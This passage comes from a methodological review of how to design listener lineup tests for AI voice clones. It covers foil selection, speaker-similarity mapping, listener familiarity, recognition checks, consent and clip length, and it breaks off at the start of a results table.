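The calculations so far treat the foils as fixed, but a clone's score can change greatly with different foils. If the foils sound nothing like the target, listeners will pick any clone that sounds like roughly the right sort of person. Listeners will often miss even the real voice if the foils are almost indistinguishable from it.

The signal detection model for lineups gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that listeners always pick the voice that best matches the target. On a scale of standard deviations, let the average match be 2.5 for the real voice, 1.5 for the clone and 0.5 for the soundalike. Each lineup has eight foils, and only their resemblance to the target changes:

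| Foils | Foils' average match | Real voice picked | Clone picked | Soundalike picked | Relative acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different from the target | −3 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 82.2% | 53.0% | 21.6% | 0.5 |
| Near-duplicates of the target | 2 | 21.6% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.2 |

In the first row, listeners pick even the soundalike 96% of the time, so the lineup hardly separates good clones from bad ones. In the last row, they pick the real voice only twice as often as chance. Relative acceptance doesn't fix this, since the same clone scores anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the foils. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies choose foils by the same rule.

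*A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model by reanalyzing published data* describes an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues in which witnesses to a filmed theft picked the suspect's face more often when the foils looked unlike him. This matches the prediction in the first row.

### Matching a description or matching the target

Police can choose foils who fit the witness's description of the culprit. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* shows how researchers imitate this with faces. Eighteen volunteers described each culprit, and the researchers looked for foils with the features that at least half the volunteers mentioned. For one culprit, these were "White male, light brown hair, early 20 s, round face."

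A researcher who chooses the other voices to fit a description knows when to stop matching, because the voices can differ in anything the description leaves out. But Pautz and colleagues point out that most people have far fewer words for voices than for faces. A description of a voice may include little beyond sex, age, accent and perhaps pitch, and people who share all of these can still sound very different.

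The alternative is to choose foils who resemble the suspect (or the target, in a clone test). This method sets no obvious limit on how similar the foils should be. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, give the extreme example of a lineup that includes the suspect's identical twin.

Research on face lineups mostly favors choosing foils by the witness's description rather than by their resemblance to the suspect. In *Lineup fairness*, witnesses distinguished guilty from innocent suspects at least as well with description-matched foils as with suspect-matched ones. *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (2021) recommends foils who fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect. In its first experiment, such foils increased correct identifications without increasing false ones.

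That advice probably doesn't apply to clones. In a police lineup with an innocent suspect, suspect-matched foils resemble him and not the culprit. *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* reports that the effect reversed, and similar foils worked better, when the researchers matched the foils to the culprit in both target-present and target-absent lineups. A clone test resembles this second arrangement, because the same foils surround the real voice, the clone and the soundalike. Foils that sound like the target will draw more picks away from the soundalike than from the target. The researcher should therefore choose foils that match the target fairly closely but are well short of near-duplicates.

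### Mapping voices by how similar they sound

Listeners can judge how alike two voices are without having to describe either. McDougall used such judgments to choose foils from six groups of 15 men, with similar ages and accents within each group. She paired each man with himself and with every other man in his group, which made 120 pairs per group. Twenty listeners per group heard the pairs as three-second clips and rated them from 1 (very similar) to 9 (very different), ignoring what the men said.

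Multidimensional scaling turns the ratings into a map. Software represents each voice as a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. If listeners rate A and B as 2 apart, B and C as 2 apart, and A and C as 4 apart, the three voices fit on a straight line. If they rate every pair as 3 apart, the voices form a triangle and the map needs a second dimension, while McDougall's maps had five dimensions.

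The dimensions are unlabeled, but researchers can check which vocal features vary along them. Average pitch was related to at least one dimension in five of the six groups. So was the lowest formant, a resonance that depends on the shape of the mouth and throat. Speaking rate mattered little, though three seconds of speech may be too short for listeners to notice it.

McDougall then took one target from each group and used the eight nearest voices as foils. In target-absent lineups, the ninth nearest voice replaced the target. For a clone test, it would be better to use the nearest voice as the soundalike and the next eight as foils, because listeners can too easily reject a soundalike who resembles the target less than every foil does.

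Unlike a list of the nearest voices, the map also shows whether the foils surround the target or the target sits at their edge. Eight foils can all be fairly close to the target but much closer to one another, which makes the target stand out.

These maps are only approximate. The five dimensions accounted for 15% to 28% of the variation in ratings, partly because listeners disagree. The eight nearest voices also came from a pool of just 14, so some may not have been very similar to the target. This could help explain why, with 15-second clips, 75% of listeners picked one target but only 29% picked each of two other targets, although each percentage comes from fewer than ten people.

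Comparing every pair in a larger pool quickly becomes impractical, because *n* voices make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. McKinley and Peterson note that 100 items require 4,950 comparisons. They used software to measure facial landmarks in 82,028 mugshots instead of asking people to compare the faces.

### Letting software search for similar voices

Speaker embeddings allow a similar search for voices. Software computes an embedding for every recording in a database, measures its cosine similarity to the target's, and lists the speakers with the most similar voices.

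Fröhlich, Dellwo and colleagues used this method in *ASR-based development of challenging speaker discrimination tests* to make a hard same-or-different test. They calculated the similarity of every pair of clips in a collection of Swiss German speech. For the "different" pairs they chose speakers with similar embeddings, and for the "same" pairs they chose clips of one speaker with dissimilar embeddings. The network's input leaves out pitch, so they also required the two speakers in a "different" pair to have average pitches within 10 Hz of each other for women and 15 Hz for men. Police cadets got 80.0% of randomly chosen pairs right but only 68.8% of the selected ones. This shows that software can make a test harder for people, but not how much the similar embeddings contributed, because the researchers also controlled the pitch and made the "same" pairs harder.

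In *Discriminating speakers using perceptual clustering interface*, O'Brien, Meunier and colleagues had software choose the five most different and the five most similar speakers from a French database of 24. Listeners sorting clips of the different speakers scored an average of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the similar speakers. But the different speakers were three women and two men, while the similar speakers were all men, so the speakers' sex may explain much of the gap in scores.

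A more direct check is to compare the software's similarity scores with listeners' ratings. *Exploring the relationship between voice similarity estimates* (Gerlach, McDougall and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings from 106 listeners on pairs drawn from ten speakers with the same southern English accent. Pairs that the software scored as more similar tended to sound more similar to listeners. The correlation was higher for English listeners than for Germans, so how well the software can stand in for listeners depends on who the listeners are. A follow-up, *Can voice similarity be assessed using an automatic speaker recognition system?* (Alexander, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), also found a positive correlation when it included speakers with different accents.

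This agreement may not extend to small differences between voices. Liu, Babel and Zhu (2024), in *A comparison of voice similarity through acoustics, human perception and deep neural network speaker verification systems*, compared seven newer networks with listeners' judgments of women who spoke both Cantonese and English. The networks' scores agreed with the listeners overall, but the relationship disappeared once the statistical model gave each pair of speakers its own baseline. Liu and colleagues conclude that software and people agree about large differences but not small ones. That may be too pessimistic, because the baselines also remove the average differences between pairs, which are what someone choosing foils wants to know.

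Software is therefore better for making a shortlist than the final choice. *Automatic assessment of voice similarity and its implications for forensic applications* (2024), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, found that a partly automatic search of a large database could identify unrelated speakers whom listeners struggle to tell apart. If the software proposes 20 candidates, they and the target form 210 pairs, few enough for listeners to rate every pair and for the ratings to be used to make a map.

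### Using one network to choose foils and score the clone

Suppose a researcher picks as foils the eight speakers whom one network rates closest to the target, then uses the same network to measure how much closer the clone is. The network's mistakes affect both steps. Some foils scored highly because they sound like the target, and others because the network overestimated their similarity.

If the network's ratings and listeners' ratings correlate at 0.5, foils that the network rates two standard deviations more similar to the target than average will be only about one standard deviation more similar by listeners' ratings. Listeners will then find the lineup easier than the network's scores suggest. The scores will also understate the clone's lead over the foils, because the researcher chose foils for their high scores, which are partly high by mistake. But if the developers trained their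 cloning system to score well on this network, the scores will overstate how close the clone is to the target, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Such a lineup is also a poor test of whether the network's scores match listeners' judgments. The foils all have similar scores, so any preference listeners show among them will have little to do with those scores.

The researcher should use different networks for the search and the scoring, and avoid any network that the cloning system itself uses. Different networks can still make the same mistakes, and the seven that Liu and colleagues tested were all trained on one collection of celebrity recordings. Human ratings of the shortlist are a better safeguard. The Cambridge thesis also found that similarity to a target may not be judged the same way for synthetic speech as for natural speech, so a network that finds good human foils may still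 score clones inaccurately.

### Accent, age and sex

Listeners quickly reject a foil of the wrong sex or accent, so a lineup of nine voices may contain only a few real candidates. Santos, Kapadia and Feinberg (2025), in *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination*, used voice conversion to give the same voices British, Polish and Mandarin accents. A thousand people judged whether pairs of clips had the same speaker. They answered "same" about 10 percentage points more often when the clips shared an accent, and about 62 points more often when the clips shared a voice.

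A broad label such as "north-eastern English" isn't always enough for choosing foils. Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2025), in *Human and automatic voice comparison with regionally variable speech samples*, tested 896 British listeners on voices that included speakers from Newcastle and Middlesbrough, whose accents people often confuse. When clips from the two places contained strongly local features, the listeners' pooled ratings had an equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common) of 7%. When the clips lacked such features, the rate was 33%. The rate for speaker recognition software rose only from 7% to 13%. There were few pairs of each kind, but the gap for listeners is large. Whoever picks the foils should therefore listen for local vowels in each clip rather than rely on where the speaker comes from.

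Foils should match the target's accent, not the clone's. If the cloning software has flattened a Yorkshire accent and the foils have equally flat accents, the lineup will not reveal the flaw.

Matching age and sex is easy if the target fits an existing database. McDougall used a database of 100 men aged 18 to 25 with the same southern English accent. A researcher who has cloned the voice of a seventy-year-old woman from Glasgow will probably have to record new foils.

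### Targets with distinctive voices

A phonetician can advise the police against holding a lineup for a man with a very unusual voice, but someone testing clones of celebrities can't avoid such voices. An unusual voice is easier to recognize, and listeners will pick a crude clone that copies its most obvious oddity over eight foils with ordinary voices.

Pitch is one source of distinctiveness. In a Danish experiment by Sørensen, described by McDougall, Paver and Nolan in *Voice distinctiveness*, listeners recognized 56% of voices with average pitch and 74% of very high or very low ones. McDougall and colleagues had people rate how different 12 men sounded from one another, four each with low, medium and high voices. The median difference rating was 7 out of 9 among the high voices and 3 in the other two groups. When the researchers shifted the pitch of the clips, the men with naturally high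 voices still sounded the most different from one another. The researchers heard a wider range of voice qualities among these men.

For a target with a high voice, high-pitched foils are necessary but may not be similar enough. The foils, and especially the soundalike, should share whatever else makes the target unusual, such as a rasp or a lisp. If a large database contains nobody suitable, the researcher could hire impersonators. If that fails too, comparing the clone and the real voice in pairs is less misleading than using a lineup in which listeners would pick even a poor imitation.

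### Human foils, cloned foils or both

If all the foils are human, listeners may notice a metallic sound or an odd pause in the clone and reject it, or pick it because it stands out, regardless of whose voice it imitates.

| Foils | What they control for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All human | Differences between the real voice, the soundalike and the foils other than identity | The clone is the only synthetic voice |
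| All cloned | Artifacts that the clone shares with the foils | The real voice and the soundalike are each the only human voice in their lineup |
| Half human, half cloned | Whether a voice is synthetic, since neither kind is ever alone | The variety may make listeners suspicious |

Santos and colleagues set a precedent for all-cloned sets by using only synthetic clips, but they were studying accents and didn't need a real voice for comparison. A clone test does need one, and one solution is to pass the real recordings through the cloning system's codec, which adds some of the same artifacts without changing the speaker. McDougall, Paver and Nolan did something similar by resynthesizing even the clips whose pitch they left alone, so that all the clips would sound equally unnatural. With the real recordings processed this way, the score would show whether the clone preserves the target's identity,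 but not whether it would pass among ordinary human voices.

Cloning can also change how similar the foils sound. The voice conversion in the brain-scanner experiment made four men sound more alike, and a system that did this to the foils would make the clone harder to pick out. Researchers should therefore have listeners rate the cloned foils instead of relying on ratings of the originals.

With half-and-half foils, four are human and four are clones of other people. The researcher can make both versions of every foil and switch which version each group of listeners hears. If the foils average 6% of the picks as humans and 3% as clones, sounding synthetic halves a voice's chances of being picked, which helps explain a low score for the target's clone. Half-and-half foils are probably the best choice when the question is about identity. All-human foils are better for testing whether the clone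 would pass unnoticed among real people. Nobody has compared the three kinds of foils in an experiment, so a pilot study should test whether the choice changes the score.

### Checking the lineup with mock witnesses

In a clone test, mock witnesses who don't know the target can pick the voice that best fits a short written description of him, such as "a man in his fifties from Leeds with a deep voice", instead of rating every voice. In a fair lineup of nine, each voice should get about 11% of the picks.

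Suppose that 90 mock witnesses hear the lineup containing the clone. Thirty pick the clone, three of the foils get 15 picks each, and the other five get three each. A common measure of effective lineup size, the number of equally plausible voices that would produce the same concentration of picks, is

effective size = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉²)

where each p is one voice's share of the picks. The clone contributes (30/90)² = 0.111, the three popular foils 3 × (15/90)² = 0.083, and the other five 5 × (3/90)² = 0.006. These add up to 0.200, so the effective size is 1 / 0.200 = 5. The nine voices work like a lineup of five.

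Chance makes the effective size a little too low. With 90 mock witnesses, a perfectly fair lineup of nine voices would usually score slightly more than eight. The measure also doesn't show which voice stands out. If a foil had drawn the 30 picks and the clone only three, the effective size would still be 5, but the lineup would be biased away from the clone instead of towards it. The researcher should therefore also report the clone's share of the picks. Here the clone drew 30 of the 90, or 33%. That is three times its fair share of 10 picks, and well outside the range of about 4 to 16 that chance would normally produce.

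All three versions of the lineup need this check. If mock witnesses pick the clone 33% of the time but the real voice only 11%, with the same foils and the same words, something about the clone is attracting them. To test whether the cause is an artifact, a second group could hear the same clips and pick the voice that sounds most artificial. For a famous target, the researcher should ask the mock witnesses afterwards whether they recognized anyone and leave out those who did.

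## Choosing listeners who know the speaker or do not

Mock witnesses must not know the target, but the people who take the lineup itself can be strangers, fans, colleagues or relatives. Strangers can compare the clone only with a recording, while relatives can draw on years of memories and may notice flaws that strangers would miss. Those memories may also lead relatives to hear the person they expect.

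### Comparing clips and recognizing a person

A friend who has heard the speaker tired, excited and ill has a good idea of how much that person's voice can vary, while a stranger who hears two clips does not. Tang and Groh, reviewing earlier research, say that people recognize a known voice from long-term memory but match unknown voices by comparing acoustic features, which is considerably less accurate.

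*The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* describes an experiment in which listeners sorted clips of two television characters by speaker. Listeners who didn't know the show typically thought there were six or seven speakers, while viewers of the show typically thought there were two. At least one viewer thought there were twelve, so watching a show doesn't guarantee knowing its voices. *Sorting Through the Impact of Familiarity when Processing Vocal Identity* reports an experiment with three speakers whom some of the listeners knew personally. Knowing the speakers helped listeners group different clips of the same speaker and separate similar clips of different speakers.

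These two skills could lead to opposite judgments of a cloned voice. A listener who is good at grouping might accept the clone as the target speaking with a cold, while one who is good at separating might hear another person.

### How well people know the voices of partners and friends

Most research on familiar voices has used celebrities or voices that listeners learned in a laboratory. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, recruited 16 couples instead. The couples had been together for just over five years on average and reported talking to each other for about 35 hours a week, which at that rate comes to more than 9,000 hours. Each participant also spent five to ten minutes learning a stranger's voice.

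The participants then heard sounds such as "um" and "mm", each lasting about 0.6 seconds, and identified each speaker as their partner, the trained voice or a new voice. They were right 91% of the time for their partner, 64% for the trained voice and 47% for the new one. A control group heard the same recordings but had to learn the partner's voice as well as the trained one. They recognized the partner's voice 63% of the time, so the partners' voices weren't unusually memorable.

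In another task, software shifted the pitch of whole sentences by two or four semitones and changed the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract. The average score for the partner's voice fell with every step, from 99% to 59% at worst. The trained voice's scores ranged from 71% down to 44%, but most of the differences from the unaltered voice were not statistically significant. Kanber and colleagues conclude that people recognize a partner more accurately but more conservatively, though they note that the partner's score started higher and so had more room to drop. A clone with slightly wrong pitch could therefore lose more credibility with the target's partner than with someone who had just learned the voice.

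Extra experience with a voice may give the brain a more detailed representation of it. *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which 26 people heard spontaneous speech from a friend or partner, a voice they had been trained to recognize, and a new voice. They answered correctly 99%, 88% and 85% of the time, respectively. Patterns of brain activity differed more from clip to clip for the friend or partner than for the other two voices. The researchers had predicted similar patterns across clips of the familiar person, since the listener recognizes one person in all of them.

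The researchers think that long and varied experience with a voice gives people a more detailed representation of it than short training can. If so, a friend may notice that a clone says a particular phrase wrong even when its timbre is right. The experiment didn't test this and wasn't designed to show what information the brain patterns contained.

Even close friends can be bad at recognizing each other's voices. *Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network* (Foulkes and Barron, 2000) studied ten male university friends who had shared accommodation for two years. The friends and two outsiders each recorded a scripted message on an answering machine from a mobile phone. The friends then tried to name the speakers from clips of eight to ten seconds. They consistently misidentified several of their friends and sometimes mistook both outsiders for members of the group.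 One man failed to recognize his own voice. The easiest speakers to name had distinctive regional accents or unusually high or low voices.

The tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the couples. Kanber and colleagues' participants chose from three voices and knew that one was their partner's, whereas the housemates had to pick out ten friends and two outsiders over a phone line. Scripted speech also hides some of a person's habits. A lineup falls between these two tasks, so researchers have to measure how often friends pick the real voice and can't assume it will be nearly every time.

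### Whether people accept clones of voices they know

Strangers could barely tell Lavan and colleagues' voice clones from real people, but the researchers caution that the clones might be less convincing to anyone who knows the original speakers well. There is little direct evidence on this, because most experiments with clones of familiar voices have tested something other than identity.

In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seventeen Mandarin-speaking listeners to judge whether the same person had spoken both sentences in a pair. Two of the four recorded speakers were acquaintances and two were strangers. The researchers made clones with voice conversion software and chose the best versions using a similarity score and the opinions of phonetics experts. Listeners correctly judged 92% of the pairs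 of real clips and 85% of the pairs with a clone. Every clone was paired with its own source, so the 85% is the share of clones that listeners accepted as the same person.

Knowing the speaker made no significant difference to listeners' accuracy, but with 17 listeners and four speakers the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Listeners answered faster when they knew the speaker and rated the pairs of clips as less similar, averaging 3.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for strangers. The researchers suggest that familiarity makes people stricter. However, the averages also include pairs of real clips, some from two different people, so the lower ratings don't show that listeners were stricter about the clones.

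Listeners in the brain-scanner experiment by Roswandowitz and colleagues also judged identity, but they had only just learned the voices, and the cloning method was old. Tang and Groh recorded whether listeners could name the celebrity in the reference clip, and in 78% of trials they could not.

People's judgments of their own clones are a poor substitute for those of other listeners. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) blended the voices of 21 participants with those of other people of similar age and background in steps of 1%, and asked the participants how much each clip sounded like themselves. On average, they stopped recognizing themselves when the other voice made up about 35% of the blend. Older participants tolerated more blending, although this effect was barely statistically significant. Participants took longest to answer when they heard an unblended clone of their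 own voice.

This experiment measured an unusual kind of identity. We hear ourselves partly through our skulls, so any recording of our own voice sounds a little wrong. Shimizu and colleagues also cite research in which people recognized their own voices less accurately than other people's. If a developer asks customers whether their voice clones sound like them, the customers may reject an excellent copy or approve a bad one.

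### Liking a clone or thinking it real

People who know a speaker can judge a clone of that speaker's voice differently from strangers. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who didn't know the speakers, also rated the voices. People who knew the speakers rated the clones the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. The more a clone sounded like its original to people who knew the voice, the higher they rated it on every trait.

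Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software moves voices towards a standard accent and style that strangers prefer. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer*. They cloned 86 non-native English speakers with three systems and had 177 people who spoke only English rate the results. The raters found the clones warmer, more authoritative, more like native speakers and even more humanlike than the originals. These ratings don't show that the clones were good likenesses, because strangers may like a polished voice even if a friend might notice that the speaker's accent is missing.

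*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on virtual characters that also measured traits. In the first, 17 students rated their lecturer's personality from memory and then rated an animated character that spoke with a clone of either the lecturer's voice or an unknown one. The second repeated this with 65 followers of two online content creators. The familiar voice brought the character's ratings closer to the real person's on likability and agreeableness for the lecturer, but only on extraversion for the creators. The researchers didn't correct for testing many traits, so some of these effects may be due to chance. In the second experiment, 17 comments mentioned recognizing the voice, often while pointing out how it differed from the original. These comments hint that the clones were recognizable,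 but the researchers hadn't asked participants who was speaking.

*A barrier or a booster?* (2026) tested whether Mandarin speakers could recognize the emotion in AI voices. The listeners identified happiness more accurately in familiar voices, but this is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted an AI voice as the speaker's own.

The remaining tests asked whether the voice was real, not whose it was. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played 28 Spanish listeners celebrity interviews and ElevenLabs clones saying the same words. For the Spanish celebrities, listeners also said whether they knew the voice. They correctly judged whether it was real 77% of the time when they knew it and 74% when they didn't, not a significant difference. The researchers cite an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about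 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

### When knowing the speaker helps the clone

Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, found signs that knowing a speaker's voice can make listeners worse at detecting AI-generated clips of it. Her article for CREST, a British center for security research, gives preliminary results from 120 listeners. They spotted about 73% of the AI-generated clips of Linus Sebastian, a YouTuber with a limited following, but only 63% of the AI-generated clips of Donald Trump. Many comments expressed strong dislike of Trump, and one listener judged a clip genuine because the speaker was an "idiot".

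Two speakers are too few to establish the cause, since the software may have copied Trump better. The article also doesn't report how often listeners called real clips of each man real, so we can't tell whether they were worse at telling real clips of Trump from fake ones or more willing to believe that any clip of him was real. Still, the comment shows one listener judging the content instead of the voice. The Swedish experiments with imitations of Carl Bildt suggest the same, since listeners who said they knew his voice were easier to fool.

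Knowing the speaker can help listeners tell voices apart, but it can also make them more willing to accept a voice as the speaker's. Suppose listeners hear one voice and say "yes, this is the target" when their sense of a match exceeds a threshold. For people who know the target well, let the average match be 3.5 standard deviations for the real voice, 2.0 for the clone and 0.5 for the soundalike. Strangers hear smaller differences, so let their averages be 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5.

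| Listeners | Threshold | Real voice accepted | Clone accepted | Soundalike accepted | Relative acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1 | 69% | 58% | 31% | 0.71 |
| Know the target, cautious | 2 | 93% | 50% | 7% | 0.50 |
| Know the target and expect to hear them | 1 | 99% | 84% | 31% | 0.78 |

The cautious and expectant listeners are equally good at telling the clone from the real voice. They differ only in their threshold, but the clone's acceptance rate is 50% among the cautious listeners and 84% among the expectant ones. Relative acceptance is also higher among the expectant listeners, because the real voice's acceptance rate was already near 100% and could rise only slightly. A researcher comparing friends with strangers should therefore also report the gap in d′ between the real voice and the clone, which is 0.3 for the strangers and 1.5 for both groups who know the target.

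The instructions can raise or lower listeners' expectation of hearing the target. Foulkes and Barron used an open test, in which any friend or none might be speaking. A lineup could likewise ask, "Do you know any of these people, and if so, who?" Naming the target in advance is closer to a phone call in which the caller gives a name. Randomly assigning listeners to the two wordings would show how much the clone's success depends on expectation.

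### Grades of familiarity

"Familiar" covers everything from ten minutes of training to a long marriage, and a result for one grade may not hold for another.

| Listeners | How they know the voice | What a test with them can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | A clip played just before the lineup | Whether the clone matches a recording | They often reject the real voice |
| Trained listeners | Practice with feedback | Whether the clone fools someone who has met the target briefly | They have heard a narrow range of speech |
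| Fans and viewers | Broadcasts, podcasts and videos | Whether a fake clip of a public figure would pass | They mostly know a public manner of speaking |
| Colleagues and acquaintances | Regular contact, often in one setting | Whether the clone would pass at work | The amount of contact varies widely |
| Partners, relatives and close friends | Years of varied conversation | Whether the clone would pass in the family | They are hard to recruit in large numbers |

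Even listeners in the same row of this table can differ greatly in how much they have heard the target's voice. The couples in Kanber and colleagues' study had been together for six months to 17 years and talked for 4 to 88 hours a week. Researchers should ask how long listeners have known the target, how often they talk, whether they talk by phone and when they last did so. Researchers can then include these answers in the statistical model instead of just splitting listeners into familiar and unfamiliar.

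### Why celebrities are convenient but limited targets

Listeners who know the speaker are easier to recruit when the speaker is a celebrity, since thousands of people know the voice and recordings are plentiful. But Barrington and colleagues point out that political speeches are unusual material, with characteristic cadences and content. A listener may recognize a politician's slogans or rhythm without paying much attention to the voice. A clone that reproduces the politician's public manner could therefore convince a fan but not his daughter, who knows how he talks at home.

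Familiarity with celebrities' voices may also work differently from familiarity with voices that listeners were trained to recognize. Kanber and colleagues describe an experiment by Fontaine and others in which averaging many recordings of a voice made it easier to identify, but only if it belonged to a celebrity. A system could also clone celebrities better than ordinary customers, because developers often train speech models on large collections of online audio, which may include the celebrities' voices.

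A celebrity is the right target for testing whether the public would believe a fake speech, but results for celebrities are weak evidence about fraud against families. McVean plans to move on to friends and relatives in later experiments.

### Checking that listeners know the voice

People who say they know a voice may be wrong. Kuch and colleagues required followers to give the creator's real name and stage name and to have watched or heard something by the creator in the previous three months. A second paper on the same experiments, *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026), reports that 15 people said they didn't know the creator and another 14 failed the name test. Giving the right names doesn't prove that someone knows the voice, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how strongly participants recognized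 it.

Testing listeners on real clips is a better check. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues played listeners recordings of the two acquaintances and dropped anyone who couldn't recognize them. A stricter test could use ten clips, five from the target and five from similar strangers, and require nine right answers. Someone guessing would pass about 1% of the time, while someone who is right 99% of the time, as Kanber and colleagues' listeners were with a friend's spontaneous speech, would almost always pass. The clips should be full sentences, because someone who is right 91% of the time, the rate for partners' "ums", would fail nearly a quarter of the time.

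The check must use clips that are not in the lineup. If researchers keep only people who accepted a particular real clip, that clip's acceptance rate is automatically 100%, which makes the clone look worse by comparison. The check should also take place at least a week before the lineup. Otherwise, listeners can compare the lineup clips with a recording they heard recently, as a stranger would.

If a study excludes listeners who can't reliably recognize the target, its score applies only to those who can. A real fraudster may well reach someone who can't, such as a nephew who hasn't called in years. Researchers should report how many listeners failed the recognition check and give the results with and without them.

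### Recruiting pairs and groups of friends

In a pair of friends, each person can be the target of one lineup and a listener for the other. Rosi and colleagues recruited such pairs and a group of strangers. Kanber and colleagues went further by matching each partner with a control listener who heard the same recordings. A clone test should use the same matching, so that differences between friends and strangers can't arise because some voices are easier to clone.

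Nobody should hear two versions of the same lineup, so each friend can give only one answer about the target. Sixteen couples would provide about 11 answers for each of the three versions, which is far too few. Getting 100 answers per version would take 150 pairs. If friends picked the real voice 95% of the time, the clone 50% and the soundalike 5%, relative acceptance would be 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.61. This interval is less than half as wide as the one in the earlier example, which also had 100 listeners per version, because friends distinguish the real voice from the soundalike so well.

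But using 150 pairs also means cloning 300 people and finding foils for each. Groups of friends require fewer clones. In a household of ten, each person's voice is familiar to nine listeners, so ten clones yield 90 answers. But listeners who hear nine lineups will soon expect a housemate in every one, and their answers aren't independent. Recruiting several such groups and giving each person two or three lineups would be a reasonable compromise.

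### The age of the listeners

Fraudsters often target older people by impersonating a younger relative, but studies of voice clones tend to recruit young adults as listeners. In Tang and Groh's benchmark, 68% of the listeners who answered a questionnaire were between 18 and 34.

*Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* compared 42 people aged 19 to 35 with 32 aged 65 to 83. They heard pairs of 0.8-second snippets from unfamiliar speakers and judged whether both came from the same person. The younger group was better at telling same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs. Neither group had an advantage with voices of its own age.

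These results don't show how well an older person would recognize a grandchild. Decades of experience might make up for being worse at matching strangers' voices, but poorer hearing might also hide a clone's defects. In the Bildt experiments, older listeners were less convinced by the imitations than younger listeners were. A study of whether a clone would fool grandparents therefore has to test grandparents, check their hearing, and assign equal numbers of older people to each version of the lineup.

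### Consent from the target and the listener

Kuch and colleagues cloned voices with their owners' permission or from material authorized for the study. Tang and Groh had an ethics board's approval to clone public figures' voices from online recordings, which is not the same as having each person's agreement. Researchers who clone a private individual's voice should get that person's consent to the cloning, to the people who will hear the clone, and to the exact words it will say, because a partner or parent will hear those words in the person's voice.

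Researchers also need to control what happens to the recordings. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues chose two open-source systems partly because these gave them more control over the speakers' data. They also used ElevenLabs, which lets users remove their data and opt out of its use for training.

Informed consent is harder to get from the listener, because a full explanation would reveal that one voice may be a clone. Shimizu and colleagues called the voices "manipulated" in their consent form, avoided the word "cloning", and explained the experiment in an interview at the end. A lineup study could do the same, then tell listeners which voice was the clone and let them withdraw their answers. The target would have to keep the cloning secret from the friend until then, so researchers should make sure both people are comfortable with this kind of concealment before they enroll.

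## How long the clips should be and how many voices to play

A listener who has lived with the target for years may recognize the target from a single "um", but one who has just met the target needs much more speech. It is easy to confuse how long the listener heard the target before the test with how long each clip in the lineup lasts. Most experiments have varied only one of the two.

### Learning a voice and recognizing it

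People need very little speech to recognize a voice they already know. *Learning Unfamiliar Voices* (Legge, Grosmann and Pieper, 1984) cites experiments from 1954 and 1966 in which about a second was enough. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* reports better-than-chance recognition from clips shorter than half a second. Longer clips still help. *Listeners’ Linguistic Experience Affects the Degree of Perceived Nativeness*, a study of accents, limited its clips to about four seconds, partly so that listeners would be less likely to recognize the celebrities among the speakers.

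Learning a stranger's voice takes longer. Legge and colleagues played students recordings of 20 women reading from Grimm's fairy tales, with about 6, 20, 60 or 120 seconds of each voice. The students then heard pairs of voices reading a different story for about 20 seconds and chose the one they had heard before. Those who had heard six seconds of each voice did no better than guessing. The best group, which had heard 60 seconds of each voice and took the test 15 minutes later, got 70% right. Students tested after the same delay who had heard 120 seconds of each voice did worse. The researchers blame boredom, which is plausible because these students had listened to the same two-minute passage 20 times. With only five voices to learn, students who heard 60 seconds of each got 87% right.

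A longer first exposure also helped in other experiments. In *The Effects of Whispers, Voice-Sample Duration, and Voice Distinctiveness* (Orchard and Yarmey, 1995), 156 students heard a mock kidnapper for either 30 seconds or eight minutes. Two days later, those who had heard eight minutes did better on a six-voice lineup. *Earwitness Testimony* (Cook and Wilding, 1997) found that people remembered a stranger's voice better after longer extracts, but a greater variety of vowels made no difference.

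These results concern the first exposure. Legge and colleagues kept the test clips about the same length throughout, so their experiment can't show how long lineup clips should be.

### Clips of 15, 30 and 60 seconds

Pautz and colleagues kept the first exposure constant and varied the length of the lineup clips. In their first experiment, 271 people heard 60 seconds of a man's side of a telephone call, did a word search for five minutes, and then heard nine voices once each. They had not been told to expect a lineup. The clips lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and about half the lineups included the man from the call. A second experiment repeated this with 270 new listeners and six voices per lineup. Both experiments used six different target speakers, with four English accents among them.

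| Voices | Clip length | Target present: picked target | Target present: picked foil | Target absent: picked someone | Published d′ | d′ counting every listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
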